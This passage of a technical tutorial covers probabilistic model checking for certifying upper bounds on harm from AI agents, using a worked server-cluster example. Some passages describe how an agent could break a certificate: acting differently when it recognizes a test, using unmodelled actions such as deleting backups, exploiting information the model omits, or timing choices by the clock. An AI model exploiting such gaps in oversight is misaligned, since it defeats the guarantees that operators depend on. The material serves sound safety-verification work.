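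This guarantee is attractive for an AI system because testing can miss a rare failure, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Computing Pmax doesn't require observing the agent or making assumptions about its goals. The result remains valid if developers retrain or replace the agent, as long as the model is still valid.

The guarantee holds only if the agent takes no actions outside the model and each action has the modelled probabilities regardless of who chooses it. The formula does not include either condition, and the model checker cannot test them.

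The first condition fails if the agent can take an action that the modeller left out. For example, the server table contains no action for deleting the backups. If the agent's account has permission to delete them, a single command from Normal could cause permanent data loss, even though the model gives zero probability of harm in one step from that state. A conventional controller with two output signals is easy to model completely, but it's much harder to list every action of an agent that can write and run its own programs.

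The second condition can fail even when the list of actions is complete, if the agent knows something relevant that the model leaves out. In Degraded, pressing on causes harm with probability 0.05. Suppose that this figure is an average: in one case in twenty a disk is about to fail and pressing on is certain to destroy data, and in the other cases it is harmless. Suppose also that the agent can read a disk warning that distinguishes the two cases. A hostile agent could press on when it sees the warning and attempt recovery otherwise. If recovery still carries its usual risk of 0.02 when there is no warning, the probability of harm in one step is

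0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069

which is above the supposed maximum of 0.05. Every number in the table is correct as an average, but the agent's choices are no longer independent of the chance events that the averages describe. The remedy is to put the disk warning into the state.

An agent can also change the probabilities gradually, for instance by postponing security updates until every fault becomes more dangerous. Modelling this also requires additional states. If the modeller is only unsure of the probabilities, an interval MDP can replace each one with a range.

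Assumptions about the agent's long-run behaviour don't lower Pmax. Forejt and colleagues define the truth of a PCTL formula relative to a class of policies, which need not include every policy. A common restriction is to "fair" policies, which, roughly speaking, do not neglect an available option forever. The pages that Jansen reproduces include a proof that fairness makes no difference to a bounded until, because a policy can behave in any way for T steps and become fair afterwards. A promise that the agent will eventually install the updates therefore doesn't help meet a threshold with a horizon, though a promise to install them within ten steps could.

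### Agents that see only part of the state

Real agents rarely observe the complete state, but the recursion chooses the worst action separately in each state, as if the agent always knew which state it was in. The result is still a valid upper bound. A policy with partial observation must treat two histories alike when they look the same to the agent. Such policies are a subset of those over which Pmax takes the maximum, and the maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set.

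Pmax can be higher than necessary, though. Suppose the agent cannot tell Normal from Degraded and only chooses between two settings. Under the "continuous" setting, it never interrupts the service, so it does careful maintenance in Normal and presses on in Degraded. Under the "stop-and-fix" setting, it does fast maintenance in Normal and recovery in Degraded. The agent knows the cluster starts in Normal, and it can change the setting at every step.

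The worst overall policy, fast maintenance followed by pressing on, requires the agent to change the setting when the cluster degrades, but the agent cannot see when that happens. Its most harmful option over three steps is to use stop-and-fix for two steps and continuous for the third. After the first step, the cluster is in Degraded with probability 0.05, and the second step causes harm with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The cluster is then in Degraded with probability 0.0515, so the third step adds 0.0515 × 0.05 = 0.002575. The total is 0.003575, compared with a Pmax of 0.004875. A bound of 0.004 would therefore hold for every agent that cannot see the cluster degrade, but a check of Pmax would reject it.

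Limited sight raises the minimum harm probability. The agent's safest policy is to use the continuous setting twice and then stop-and-fix, which has a harm probability of 0.000698. It cannot achieve the cluster's Pmin of 0.000414. A low Pmin therefore shows only that an agent with full sight could meet a bound.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) also specifies what the agent can observe, and Volk and colleagues show how to analyze such models in Storm. The calculation is harder because the agent's choice in one state is tied to its choice in every state that looks the same, so the program can no longer maximize in each state separately. If Pmax is already low enough, this harder calculation is unnecessary.

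The certificate therefore still holds if an agent observes less than the model contains, but it may not hold if the agent observes something the model leaves out, as the agent with the disk warning does.

### Pessimism and the induced chain

The main practical objection to Pmax is that it is often too high to be useful. If any available action causes harm with probability 0.3, then Pmax is at least 0.3 in that state for every horizon of one step or more, even if no sensible agent would choose that action. Useful agents tend to have such actions. For example, an agent that can restore a database can usually also overwrite it, so a model that includes both operations may have a Pmax close to 1. Passing the check means the surroundings are safe however the agent uses its powers, and few systems with valuable powers are built that way.

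The operator can respond by removing some of the agent's available actions. Disabling fast maintenance, for example, lowers Pmax at T = 3 from 0.004875 to 0.000995, which is just within the bound of 0.001. The bound then holds however the agent behaves in Degraded. A shield automates this approach by blocking actions whose modelled harm probability is too high.

The other response is to inspect the policy. If the policy is known, the model checker can analyze the chain it induces and compute the actual probability of harm in the model instead of a worst case. This also works if the policy makes random choices. Suppose the agent follows the standard policy but, in each state, takes the other action one time in a hundred. Each row of the chain is a mixture of the two actions' rows. The chance of degrading becomes 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0104, and the chance of harm in Degraded becomes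 0.0203. The probability of harm within three steps rises from 0.000414 to about 0.000437, much less than it would if the agent always took the other action.

Gross and Spieker list several studies that verify learned policies through the induced chain. The method requires the policy's choice in every state the chain can reach, so a neural network has to be run on each of those states. A network with internal memory needs a larger chain. The result applies only to the policy that was analyzed, so retraining requires a new analysis, whereas a bound on Pmax would still apply.

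Partial knowledge of the policy is also useful. If an engineer can show that the agent always works carefully in Normal, but knows nothing about its behaviour in Degraded, the engineer can fix the choice in Normal and leave the one in Degraded open. The result is a smaller MDP with a Pmax of 0.000995, the same as when the operator disables fast maintenance. However, the finding about the agent may no longer hold after its next update, whereas a disabled action stays disabled even if the agent changes.

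### The agent's choices and the environment's

So far, the agent has made all the choices in the server cluster. In most models, the environment makes some of them. These can be the actions of a user or an attacker or, in an example from Kwiatkowska and Parker, the scheduling of components that run in parallel. An MDP represents all choices as actions and does not distinguish the agent's from the environment's.

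For Pmax this makes no difference as long as the agent is unknown. The maximum then assumes the worst from both the agent and its environment, including the case in which they act together. It matters as soon as the question is how well the agent can protect the system. Suppose that customers control the pace of maintenance in Normal, because they can demand urgent changes, and that the agent decides only what to do in Degraded. The four policies in the table above now describe four combinations of customers and agent:

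| Question about the first three steps | Customers | Agent | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the worst that can happen? | always urgent | presses on | 0.004875 |
| What can the agent guarantee, whatever the customers do? | always urgent | recovers | 0.00203 |
| What can patient customers guarantee, whatever the agent does? | never urgent | presses on | 0.000995 |
| What is the best that can happen? | never urgent | recovers | 0.000414 |

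An MDP's Pmax answers the question in the top row, and its Pmin answers the one in the bottom row. Pmin would be the wrong measure of what the agent can achieve here, because it assumes that the customers try as hard as the agent does to prevent harm. The guarantee of 0.00203 requires a minimum over the agent's actions and a maximum over the customers'. A model that assigns the choices to different parties is a stochastic game. When the parties move in turn, the recursion changes only slightly, taking the maximum in states where the environment chooses and the minimum in states where the agent does.

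A game is the right model when the agent's policy is still being designed and the environment may respond to it in statistically unpredictable ways. If the agent's policy is already fixed, only the environment's choices remain and an MDP is sufficient. For example, if the agent is committed to recovery, the Pmax of the remaining MDP is again 0.00203. If the agent is an unverified AI system, a game can underestimate the probability of harm, because the minimum is calculated as if the system did its best to avoid harm. If the customers' behaviour follows stable frequencies, the modeller can replace their choices with probabilities, but an attacker's choices should remain nondeterministic because an attacker has no reason to keep to past frequencies.

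Games with two opposed sides are a simplification. Santos, in a doctoral thesis on verifying such models, observes that strict competition does not reflect all system behaviours. Customers want fast changes and reliable data, and do not want to cause an outage. Santos therefore also analyzes Nash equilibria, in which no participant can do better by changing strategy alone, and selects those with the highest total benefit. The analysis also allows coalitions of agents that coordinate their actions. Equilibria suit systems whose participants have known objectives and pursue them competently. For a learned policy whose objectives are uncertain, an equilibrium gives no upper bound on harm, because the policy may depart from it even if that lowers its own payoff.

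## CSL: a probability bound on harm within a span of clock time

PCTL's horizon counts steps of the model, which is adequate if the steps come at regular intervals, but machine failures and customer requests don't. Suppose the server cluster runs for about 100 hours on average before it degrades, and then stays degraded for about an hour. If every change of state counts as a step, the cluster is certain to degrade at the first step, and about 2% of such episodes end in harm at the second. The probability of harm within three steps is then about 2%, but the first step alone takes about 100 hours on average, so this figure is of little use for estimating the risk over the next three hours.

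One remedy is to divide time into equal slices and let the model stay in the same state for most of them. The cluster's table works this way if each step lasts an hour. But the model allows only one change of state per slice, so the cluster cannot degrade and come to harm within the same hour. Shorter slices reduce this error but lengthen the computation. CSL (continuous stochastic logic) needs no slices because its models run in continuous time.

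### Rates instead of probabilities

A continuous-time Markov chain uses a table of rates instead of the step-based chain's table of probabilities. A rate of 0.01 per hour from Normal to Degraded means that in a very short time dt, the cluster makes this move with probability 0.01 × dt. The waiting time for a move with rate λ is exponentially distributed, so the move occurs by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and the mean wait is 1/λ (Katoen, *Verifying Continuous-Time Markov Chains*).

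Suppose that under the standard policy the cluster moves from Normal to Degraded at a rate of 0.01 per hour, from Degraded to Normal at 0.90 per hour, and from Degraded to Harm at 0.02 per hour. The cluster leaves Degraded by whichever of the last two transitions happens first, so the total rate of leaving is 0.92 per hour. A stay in Degraded therefore lasts 1/0.92 hours on average, or about 65 minutes, and ends in harm with probability 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%.

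The exponential distribution is memoryless. A cluster that has spent ten hours in Degraded has the same probability of leaving it within the next hour, about 60%, as one that has just entered it. The model can therefore ignore how long the cluster has been in its current state.

### The time-bounded until

*Verifying Continuous Time Markov Chains* (Aziz, Sanwal and colleagues, 1996) introduced CSL, which extends CTL and PCTL to continuous-time Markov chains. The path condition A U[0,T] B holds if B is true at some moment t no later than T and A is true at every moment before t. The harm threshold is still P≤p [ F≤T harm ], but T is now in clock time and no longer has to be a whole number. The PRISM manual gives an example with a bound of 6.5 time units.

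The original grammar has only one kind of probability bound, "greater than c", so it expresses a harm threshold by negating the formula "harm occurs within T with a probability above p". The original until operator, however, can link more than two conditions, each with its own time interval. A single formula can require the cluster to run normally, degrade within a day and come to harm within a day and an hour. Aziz and colleagues give an example that asks whether a four-state chain moves from output a to output b within four seconds with a probability above 0.03. They calculate the probability as an integral and find that it is below 1/45, so the formula is false.

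Their main result is that a program can always decide whether a CSL formula is true. This was not obvious, because the probabilities involve powers of e, which a program can only approximate. Computing more digits eventually shows whether a probability is above or below the bound, unless the two are exactly equal. To handle that case, Aziz and colleagues write each probability as a sum of exponentials. They then use the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem from number theory to show that the sum either reduces to a number the program can compare with the bound exactly, using algebra, or cannot equal a rational bound.

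The proof did not yield a practical program. Zhang, Jansen and colleagues (2012) report in *Efficient CSL Model Checking Using Stratification* that the running time of the proof's procedure may grow faster than exponentially with the length of the formula. They also report a later finding that the procedure gives wrong answers for some chains that can return from a later condition of the formula to an earlier one. They fix this by adding to each state a record of how far the path has progressed through the formula. A plain harm threshold does not have this problem, because every state satisfies its first condition, "true", and the chain never leaves Harm.

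### A step chain with a Poisson clock

In 2000, Christel Baier, Boudewijn Haverkort, Holger Hermanns and Joost-Pieter Katoen published the algorithm that made CSL practical. It covers formulas with a single until operator, which is enough for a harm threshold, and approximates the probability to any accuracy the user chooses. It relies on uniformisation, an older numerical method that turns a continuous-time chain into a discrete-time chain whose steps occur at random times.

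The chain can be modeled with a clock that rings at random moments, at an average rate q that is the same in every state. The cluster can move only when the clock rings. At each ring it makes a given move with probability (rate of the move)/q, and otherwise stays where it is. If q is at least as high as the total rate of leaving any state, these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the cluster behaves exactly as it does in the original chain. In Normal, for example, a clock that rings once an hour on average and triggers a move with probability 1/100 produces an exponential wait with a mean of 100 hours.

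The highest total rate in the cluster is 0.92, so q = 1 per hour is enough. The probabilities at each ring are then 0.99 and 0.01 from Normal, and 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 from Degraded. These are the rows of the step chain under the standard policy, so its results for N(n), the probability of harm within n steps from Normal, also hold for n rings.

The number of rings in t hours is random and has a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly n rings is

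ψ(n) = e^(−qt) × (qt)ⁿ / n!

and the probability of harm within t hours is the average of the step results, weighted by these probabilities:

P(harm within t) = ψ(0) × N(0) + ψ(1) × N(1) + ψ(2) × N(2) + …

For t = 3 hours and a start in Normal, the terms are:

| Rings in 3 hours | Probability | Harm within that many steps | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0498 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1494 | 0 | 0 |
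| 2 | 0.2240 | 0.000200 | 0.0000448 |
| 3 | 0.2240 | 0.000414 | 0.0000928 |
| 4 | 0.1680 | 0.000629 | 0.0001057 |
| 5 | 0.1008 | 0.000844 | 0.0000851 |
| 6 | 0.0504 | 0.001059 | 0.0000534 |
| 7 or more | 0.0335 | 0.00138 (average) | 0.0000464 |

The products add up to 0.000428.

The sum has infinitely many terms, but the program can stop early. The omitted terms add up to at most the probability of more rings than the sum covers. For the cluster, stopping after 14 rings keeps the error below one in a million. The truncated sum is slightly too low, so the program should add the maximum possible error before comparing the result with an upper bound on harm. The number of terms grows roughly in proportion to q × t, and the fastest move in the model sets q. A model that combines disk failures over years with network events every millisecond therefore needs an enormous number of terms.

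*Model-checking algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains* (2003), the journal paper on this work, adds a way to shrink the model before checking it. States that behave alike can be merged without changing whether any formula is true. For example, ten interchangeable machines, each working or failed, have 1,024 combinations, but a model that only counts the failed machines has 11 states.

### Three hours against three steps

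The probability of harm is 0.000428 within three hours and 0.000414 within three steps, although three hours contain three rings on average. The two differ because the number of rings varies and harm takes at least two moves. Three extra rings add more risk than three missing rings remove, since the risk cannot fall below zero. The probability of harm is 0 with no rings and 0.001059 with six, which averages to 0.000529, compared with 0.000414 for three rings. The limit at zero does not affect the probabilities for two and four rings, which also average 0.000414.

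The two probabilities differ by only about 3%, but that could determine whether a bound is met. For example, a bound of 0.00042 holds for three steps but fails for three hours. At ten steps and ten hours, both probabilities round to 0.00192.

The step chain meets a bound of zero at T = 1, but the continuous-time model does not meet it at any positive horizon, because the cluster can degrade and come to harm within any span, however short. The probability of harm is about 0.000075 within one hour and about three in a hundred million within one minute.

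CSL can also describe the long run, through a steady-state operator that Baier and colleagues added to the original logic. In PRISM's notation, `S<0.01 [ num_sensors < min_sensors ]` means that the long-run probability of having too few operational sensors is less than 1%. The operator suits equipment that fails and returns to service, but it is useless for permanent harm, because the cluster's long-run probability of being in Harm is 1.

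### What a step is

For an AI system, the choice between PCTL and CSL depends on what the modeller counts as a step. In a robot, a step is usually a control cycle, in which the program reads its sensors and issues a command. If it runs ten cycles a second, a one-hour horizon is 36,000 steps. PCTL is adequate here because the cycles have a fixed length, so counting steps measures time.

A language-model agent has no such cycle. A step could be a tool call (one use of an outside program, such as a search engine or a command line), which may take anywhere from a fraction of a second to several hours. Or a step could be a message from the user, in which case the agent may make hundreds of tool calls within a single step. Counting calls is reasonable if the danger comes from the agent's actions, since an agent waiting for a download does nothing harmful, but it is a poor measure if harm can also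 occur during the wait, such as when a failed disk leaves the only copy of the data on one machine.

Suppose the agent in the cluster has the same chance of trouble at each step but takes a step every minute instead of every hour. Every step-bounded formula keeps its truth value, but the probability of harm within a day rises from about 0.5% to about 27%. A regulator who cares about harm per day therefore needs either a horizon in clock time or a limit on the number of steps per day.

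Changing the length of a step means changing both the horizon T and the table of probabilities. If the original cluster is modelled in half-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, the probabilities of the three moves become 0.005, 0.45 and 0.01. If T stays at 3, the formula covers only 90 minutes, and the probability of harm drops from 0.000414 to 0.000127 even though the cluster hasn't changed. Doubling T to 6 but keeping the old table gives 0.00106, which is far too high. Making both changes gives 0.000419, and using 180 one-minute steps, with the table adjusted to match, gives a result that rounds to 0.000428, the continuous-time value.

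The same mistake is harder to see with tool calls. If an agent starts bundling ten commands into one script, a horizon of 1,000 calls covers up to ten times as many commands. The old table then understates the risk of each call, but the formula looks the same.

Some thresholds concern the order of actions as well as the time they take. *Model Checking Markov Chains with Actions and State Labels*, by Baier, Cloth and colleagues, presents a logic for this purpose called *asCSL*. A formula in asCSL can bound the probability of a given sequence of actions within a time limit. The paper's example is a data buffer that fills within 7.3 time units with only correctable errors on the way. For an agent, such a formula could limit the probability that it deletes a backup and then overwrites the original within an hour.

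To use clock time, CSL assumes that the wait in each state is exponentially distributed. Under this assumption, a repair that takes 65 minutes on average has about a 1.5% chance of finishing within the first minute, which is impossible if every repair begins with a 20-minute restart. The modeller can fix this by splitting Degraded into stages that the cluster must pass through in turn. With four equal stages and the same mean, the chance of finishing within a minute falls below one in a million, but the model has more states. Exponential waits also imply constant rates, which are doubtful for events that tend to occur together, such as an agent repeating the same mistake on every server it visits, and for attackers, who can choose when to act.

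Before CSL existed, Alur, Courcoubetis and Dill allowed other waiting times in *Model-Checking for Probabilistic Real-Time Systems*, such as a delay equally likely to fall anywhere between two and four seconds. But Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (1999) point out in *Automatic Verification of Real-time Systems with Discrete Probability Distributions* that this method cannot check numerical bounds on probability. It therefore cannot check a harm threshold.

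### Policies that watch the clock

Adding actions to a continuous-time Markov chain gives a continuous-time Markov decision process, in which each action has its own rates. The harm threshold again depends on the highest probability of harm that any policy can bring about. *Efficient Computation of Time-Bounded Reachability Probabilities in Uniform Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Haverkort and colleagues, 2004) describes this maximum, for a set of bad states, as the sharpest bound p guaranteed under all "relevant" policies, so the value of p depends on which policies count as relevant.

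Their algorithm applies when the total rate of leaving is the same for all states and actions. It combines the recursion for Pmax with the Poisson weights. It works backwards from the last ring included and chooses the most harmful action for each state and number of rings. If the server cluster's full table of actions gives the probabilities at each ring of a clock that rings once an hour, the maximum probability of harm within three hours is about 0.00497, compared with 0.004875 for three steps.

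Baier and colleagues prove that no policy without a clock can exceed this maximum, even if it chooses at random or keeps a record of every state it has passed through. A policy that uses a clock may do more harm, because the number of events so far does not determine how much time is left.

The earlier example, with a waiting state W and a choice between actions a and b in state S, shows the difference. Suppose events occur at a rate of one per hour, the first event always takes the system from W to S, and the horizon is one hour. As before, a can cause harm at the next event, with probability 0.1, and b can cause harm only at the event after that, with probability 0.3.

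Action b is more dangerous but needs one more event, so it is the worse choice only if the system reaches S with more than about 46 minutes left.

| Policy | Harm within one hour |
|---|---|
| Always a | 0.0264 |
| Always b | 0.0241 |
| b with more than 46 minutes left, otherwise a | 0.0281 |

Without a clock, the history gives the policy no information, because the policy always reaches S after exactly one event. Randomly mixing a and b gives a value between those in the first two rows. A check that considers only policies without a clock would therefore accept a bound of 0.027, which a policy with a clock violates.

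Nearly any software agent can read the time, so a certificate for an agent whose policy nobody has inspected should use the maximum probability of harm over policies with a clock. Such policies are harder to analyze, but *Finite Optimal Control for Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs and Continuous-Time Markov Games* (2010) proves that they need only the current state and the time, not the whole history, to achieve the maximum. In practice, an approximation is enough. *Continuous-Time Markov Decisions based on Partial Exploration* (2018) defines a policy as ε-optimal if its probability of reaching the target is within ε of the best possible value.

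A policy without a clock can still estimate the time when the rates of leaving differ between states. An agent that has passed through a state with a mean stay of 100 hours has probably used more of the horizon than one that has passed through a state with a mean stay of an hour. *Optimal Time-Abstract Schedulers for CTMDPs and Markov Games* (2010) explains that this is why policies that remember which states they visited usually achieve a different maximum from those that only count events.

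### Probabilistic timed automata

Many systems have fixed delays and deadlines, which exponential distributions represent badly. Suppose an agent asks an operator for approval and cancels the request after exactly ten minutes without an answer. An exponential timeout with the same mean would expire within the first minute almost 10% of the time.

A probabilistic timed automaton represents such deadlines directly. Kwiatkowska and colleagues introduced it in 1999 as the "probabilistic timed graph". It has a finite set of nodes and some clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can reset clocks to zero. An invariant limits how long the system may stay in a node, and a guard specifies when it may leave. Within these limits, the system can leave at any time, and this choice is treated like an action in an MDP. The next node is then random.

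*Verifying Soft Deadlines with Probabilistic Timed Automata* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2000) gives a small example in which a process sends a packet when its clock shows between 4 and 5 milliseconds. Each send causes an error with probability 0.01. Otherwise the process resets the clock, waits exactly 3 milliseconds and starts again. Suppose an error is permanent and the horizon is 20 milliseconds. If the process always sends as early as possible, it sends at 4, 11 and 18 milliseconds, and the probability of an error is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.0297. If it always sends as late as possible, it sends only at 5 and 13 milliseconds, and the probability is 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. An upper bound of 0.02 therefore fails for the automaton as a whole, although some timings satisfy it.

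The logic for these models, PTCTL, can start a clock of its own when the checking of a formula begins. With z as that clock, the harm threshold becomes

¬ z.[ true ∃U (harm ∧ z ≤ T) ]>p

which means that no policy reaches harm with a probability above p while z is at most T. The symbol ∃ stands for "some policy", and PTCTL also has a version with ∀ for "every policy".

A policy that is free to choose when it moves could fit infinitely many moves into a finite span, so that time never reaches the horizon. Step-based models do not have this problem. No real system can behave this way, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues restrict the analysis to policies under which time increases without limit.

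Clocks take real values, so the model has infinitely many states. The model checker groups clock values that no guard, invariant or formula can distinguish and obtains a finite MDP, to which the usual methods apply. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of clocks. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say this makes the basic method impractical without optimization, and they list two improvements that handle whole sets of clock values at once. They also describe an extension in which a transition sets a clock to a random value, such as one drawn from a normal distribution.

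*Model Checking of Continuous-Time Markov Chains Against Timed Automata Specifications* puts the clocks in the requirement instead of the system. It models the system as an ordinary continuous-time Markov chain and writes the requirement as a timed automaton that accepts or rejects each path. The result is the probability that a path is accepted. A threshold can then cover, for example, only harm that occurs more than ten minutes after an alert, when the operator has had time to act.

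## Expected cost, budgets and quantiles instead of a fixed bound

All the thresholds so far fix a horizon and compare the probability of harm with a bound. They don't account for the size of the harm or how much work the agent gets done, and someone has to choose the horizon. In the late 1990s, researchers began to extend the logics with costs, which allow other kinds of limit.

### Expected cost within a horizon

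A reward structure attaches a number, zero or more, to states or transitions of a model. The literature calls these numbers rewards even when they measure damage, energy or money, so "cost" is often the better word. PRISM adds up the costs along each path, and its R operator puts a bound on the expected total, which is the average over all paths weighted by their probabilities. The formula

R{"damage"}≤c [ C≤T ]

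means that the expected damage accumulated within T steps is at most c.

The computation resembles the recursion for probabilities. If r(s, s′) is the cost of moving from s to s′, the expected cost over the next k steps is

E(s, k) = the sum over all next states s′ of P(s, s′) × [ r(s, s′) + E(s′, k−1) ]

with E(s, 0) = 0. In an MDP, the model checker takes the maximum over the actions, as it does for Pmax.

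Suppose that in the server cluster only the move from Degraded to Harm has a cost, L. Harm happens at most once, so the expected cost within T steps is L times the probability of harm within T steps. When harm has a single size, requiring the expected cost to be at most B is therefore the same as requiring the probability of harm to be at most B/L.

A bound on probability and a bound on expected cost can give different results when harms differ in size. Suppose policy A causes harm of size 1 with probability 0.01, and policy B causes harm of size 1,000 with probability 0.00001. Both have an expected cost of 0.01, so any bound on expected cost treats them alike. A probability bound of 0.001 rejects A and accepts B, even though B's harm is a thousand times larger. Expected cost includes the size of the harm, but doesn't reflect whether the damage comes in many small accidents or one catastrophe.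 Averaging may suit a company with a million independent clusters, which can expect about ten of B's disasters and budget for them. It suits a company with one cluster much less well if a single loss of size 1,000 would bankrupt it.

Each severity can have its own probability bound. If the limit is 0.02 for harm of any size and one in a million for harm of size 1,000, A would be accepted and B rejected.

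Expected cost has the advantage that it can include lesser harms and count every occurrence. In the cluster, a reward structure can assign a cost of 1 to every step of slow service in Degraded and 1,000 to permanent data loss. Under the standard policy, the cluster spends an average of 1.05 of its first 100 steps in Degraded, and its probability of harm is 0.0211, so the expected cost is about 22.1. However, this result depends heavily on someone's judgment that one data loss is as bad as a thousand steps of slow service.

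The expected cost also depends on whether the modeller assigns the cost to the state Harm or to the move into it. If the state has a cost of 1, the cluster incurs that cost again at every step after the damage. The expected total over 100 steps is then about 1, the average number of steps spent in Harm. This is a reasonable measure of downtime, but it is about fifty times the probability of harm.

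### A budget instead of a step count

Often an agent has to stop when it has used up its energy or money, or finished a certain amount of work, rather than after a fixed number of steps. Reward-bounded reachability expresses a limit on harm before that point:

P≤p [ F{"jobs"}≤b harm ]

This means the system has a probability of at most p of reaching harm before the total number of jobs exceeds b. An ordinary horizon is the special case where every move adds 1 to the total. Volk and colleagues use the same kind of formula in Storm to plot the highest probability of winning a children's board game within k rounds, for every k from 0 to 40.

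The recursion tracks the remaining budget instead of the remaining steps. *Model Checking Durational Probabilistic Systems*, by Laroussinie and Sproston, gives the rule for an MDP whose moves have whole-number durations, which can also represent costs. From state s with budget i, an action of cost d leaves budget i − d in the next state, and the model checker picks the action with the highest average probability. A path that exceeds the budget contributes 0.

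Suppose that in Normal, a careful step completes one maintenance job and a fast step completes ten, and that no jobs get done in Degraded. For the standard policy with b jobs left, the equations are

N(b) = 0.99 × N(b−1) + 0.01 × D(b−1)

D(b) = 0.90 × N(b) + 0.08 × D(b) + 0.02

with N(0) = 0. In the second equation, D(b) appears on both sides because a recovery attempt uses none of the budget and may leave the cluster in Degraded. The model checker therefore has to solve an equation at each budget level. Laroussinie and Sproston avoid this by excluding models with loops that cost nothing.

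The budget can reverse a comparison between policies. With recovery in Degraded in both cases, the probabilities of harm are:

| Maintenance in Normal | Harm within 10 steps | Harm within 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| careful | 0.0019 | 0.0022 |
| fast | 0.0092 | 0.0011 |

Fast maintenance is almost five times as dangerous per step but half as dangerous per job, because it finishes ten jobs in one step. The first column applies if the agent works for a fixed shift, and the second applies if it stops when the work is done.

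A budget does not limit the risk from actions with zero cost, so if any dangerous action has zero cost, a time limit is needed as well. For example, if careful jobs did not count towards the budget, the cluster could run them forever and would eventually reach Harm with probability 1, even with b = 0.

The traditional algorithm stores the amount spent as part of the state. In *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hahn and Hartmanns (2016) point out that this multiplies the number of states by roughly the size of the budget, so the program often runs out of memory. They present three algorithms that avoid the enlarged model. Two of them first reduce the model until every remaining move costs 1, then apply the ordinary recursion over steps. For example, under the standard policy an episode in Degraded ends in harm with probability about 0.0217, so we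 can remove Degraded and treat each job as a single move that causes harm with probability 0.01 × 0.0217, or 0.000217. Ten such moves give the 0.0022 in the table.

As with a horizon, the worst policy may depend on how much of the budget is left. Hahn and Hartmanns note that knowing the current state and the cost so far is always enough for a policy to reach the maximum. They also report that, for probabilistic timed automata, the problem is solvable when the budget limits time or costs per move, but undecidable in general when costs build up over time at rates that differ between states.

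Large budgets can make checking hard even for Markov chains. Laroussinie and Sproston show that checking a probability bound is NP-hard when moves can have arbitrary whole-number durations, so an efficient algorithm for every case is unlikely to exist.

With several budgets, the recursion tracks what remains of each. A horizon of 1,000 steps and a budget of 200 jobs give about 200,000 combinations for every state of the model. The program can process them in order, because the result for each combination depends only on those with the same or less remaining. If different harms have different budgets, the program must also record which harms have already occurred. In *Maximal Cost-Bounded Reachability Probability on Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes*, Fu (2013) proves a similar result for several budgets in continuous time, where a policy needs only the current state and the costs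 so far to reach the maximum probability.

### Quantiles

With a horizon of 50 steps and a bound of 0.01, the cluster fails under the standard policy. With a horizon of 47, it passes. If the author of the specification chose 50 only because it is a round number, the verdict has little meaning. A quantile query leaves the horizon open and asks for the largest T at which the bound still holds:

P≤0.01 [ F≤? harm ]

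The probability of harm is 0.00983 within 47 steps and 0.01004 within 48, so the answer is 47.

Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, brought such queries into model checking after working with an operating systems group that wanted to fix the probability and compute the budget. One of their examples is the smallest energy budget that gives a system more than a 98% chance of completing all its tasks, even in the worst case. For an upper bound on harm, their definition gives the upper limit of the budgets that satisfy the formula. Since budgets can be fractions, this limit is 48 for the cluster, and the bound holds for every budget below 48.

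For a simple horizon, the program runs the same recursion as before, increasing T by one step at a time, but stops when the probability exceeds p. This takes 48 rounds for the cluster and also gives the probabilities for all smaller horizons. Similarly, a single run of Hahn and Hartmanns' algorithms gives the probability for every budget up to the largest one considered.

But the search never ends if the probability never exceeds p. Ummels and Baier therefore first compute q, the probability of harm without any horizon. If q is at most p, the quantile is infinite. Otherwise they prove that it is at most

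k × n × c × mⁿ

where n is the number of states the system can pass through before harm, c is the largest cost of a state, m is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities, and k is a whole number that grows slowly as p approaches q. The cluster has n = 2, c = 1, m = 100 and k = 1, so the search must stop by step 20,000.

If harm is possible from a state, some route leads to it in at most n moves, each with a probability of at least 1/m. The probability of harm within the next n steps is therefore at least 1/mⁿ, or one in 10,000 for the cluster. After 10,000 rounds of two steps each, the probability of having avoided harm is below 37%. The limit is far above the true answer of 47 and grows exponentially with the number of states, but it guarantees that the search ends.

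For Markov chains, Ummels and Baier give a faster method. They compute the probabilities for 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, each from the one before, and then find the quantile by binary search. This is efficient when the individual costs are small numbers. For MDPs, their method may take exponential time.

If the policy is unknown, the quantile is the largest horizon at which Pmax is still within the bound:

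| Bound p | Longest horizon, standard policy | Longest horizon, any policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 47 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 490 | 45 |

For a bound of p = 0, the quantile is the longest horizon over which harm is impossible, which is a single step for the cluster. Computing this quantile first would reveal any threshold that holds only because its horizon is too short for harm to occur. This takes little computation because, as Ummels and Baier show, it only requires finding the shortest path to harm.

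Engineers often use the mean time to failure instead, and PRISM can compute it by adding 1 for each step until harm. Laroussinie and Sproston's logic has a separate operator for expected time. Under the standard policy, the cluster's mean time to harm is 4,650 steps, almost a hundred times the quantile for p = 0.01. The mean can also hide early failures. A system that fails at its first step with probability 0.02, and otherwise after exactly 10,000 steps, has a mean of about 9,800, but it violates a bound of 0.01 immediately. Hahn and Hartmanns regard the mean as a good first indicator, but expect domain experts to want the whole distribution.

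A quantile still requires someone to choose p, and it doesn't describe the risk after the horizon it returns. Of two systems with the same quantile, one may reach a risk of 1.1% at the next step while the other is certain to fail. A quantile is also easy to misread as a safe operating period that can be repeated. Suppose a step lasts an hour and an operator returns the cluster to Normal every 47 hours. Each period has a risk of just under 1%, but a year contains 186 of them, and the probability of harm in at least one is about 84%.

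With several budgets there may be no single largest value, because a system might tolerate either more time or more spending. *Computing quantiles in Markov chains with multi-dimensional costs* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2017) studies this case.

### Task success against harm

The safest agent is often one that does nothing, so a limit on harm is more informative alongside a measure of success. In PRISM, a multi-objective query combines the two:

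multi( R{"jobs"}max=? [ C<=3 ], P<=0.001 [ F<=3 harm ] )

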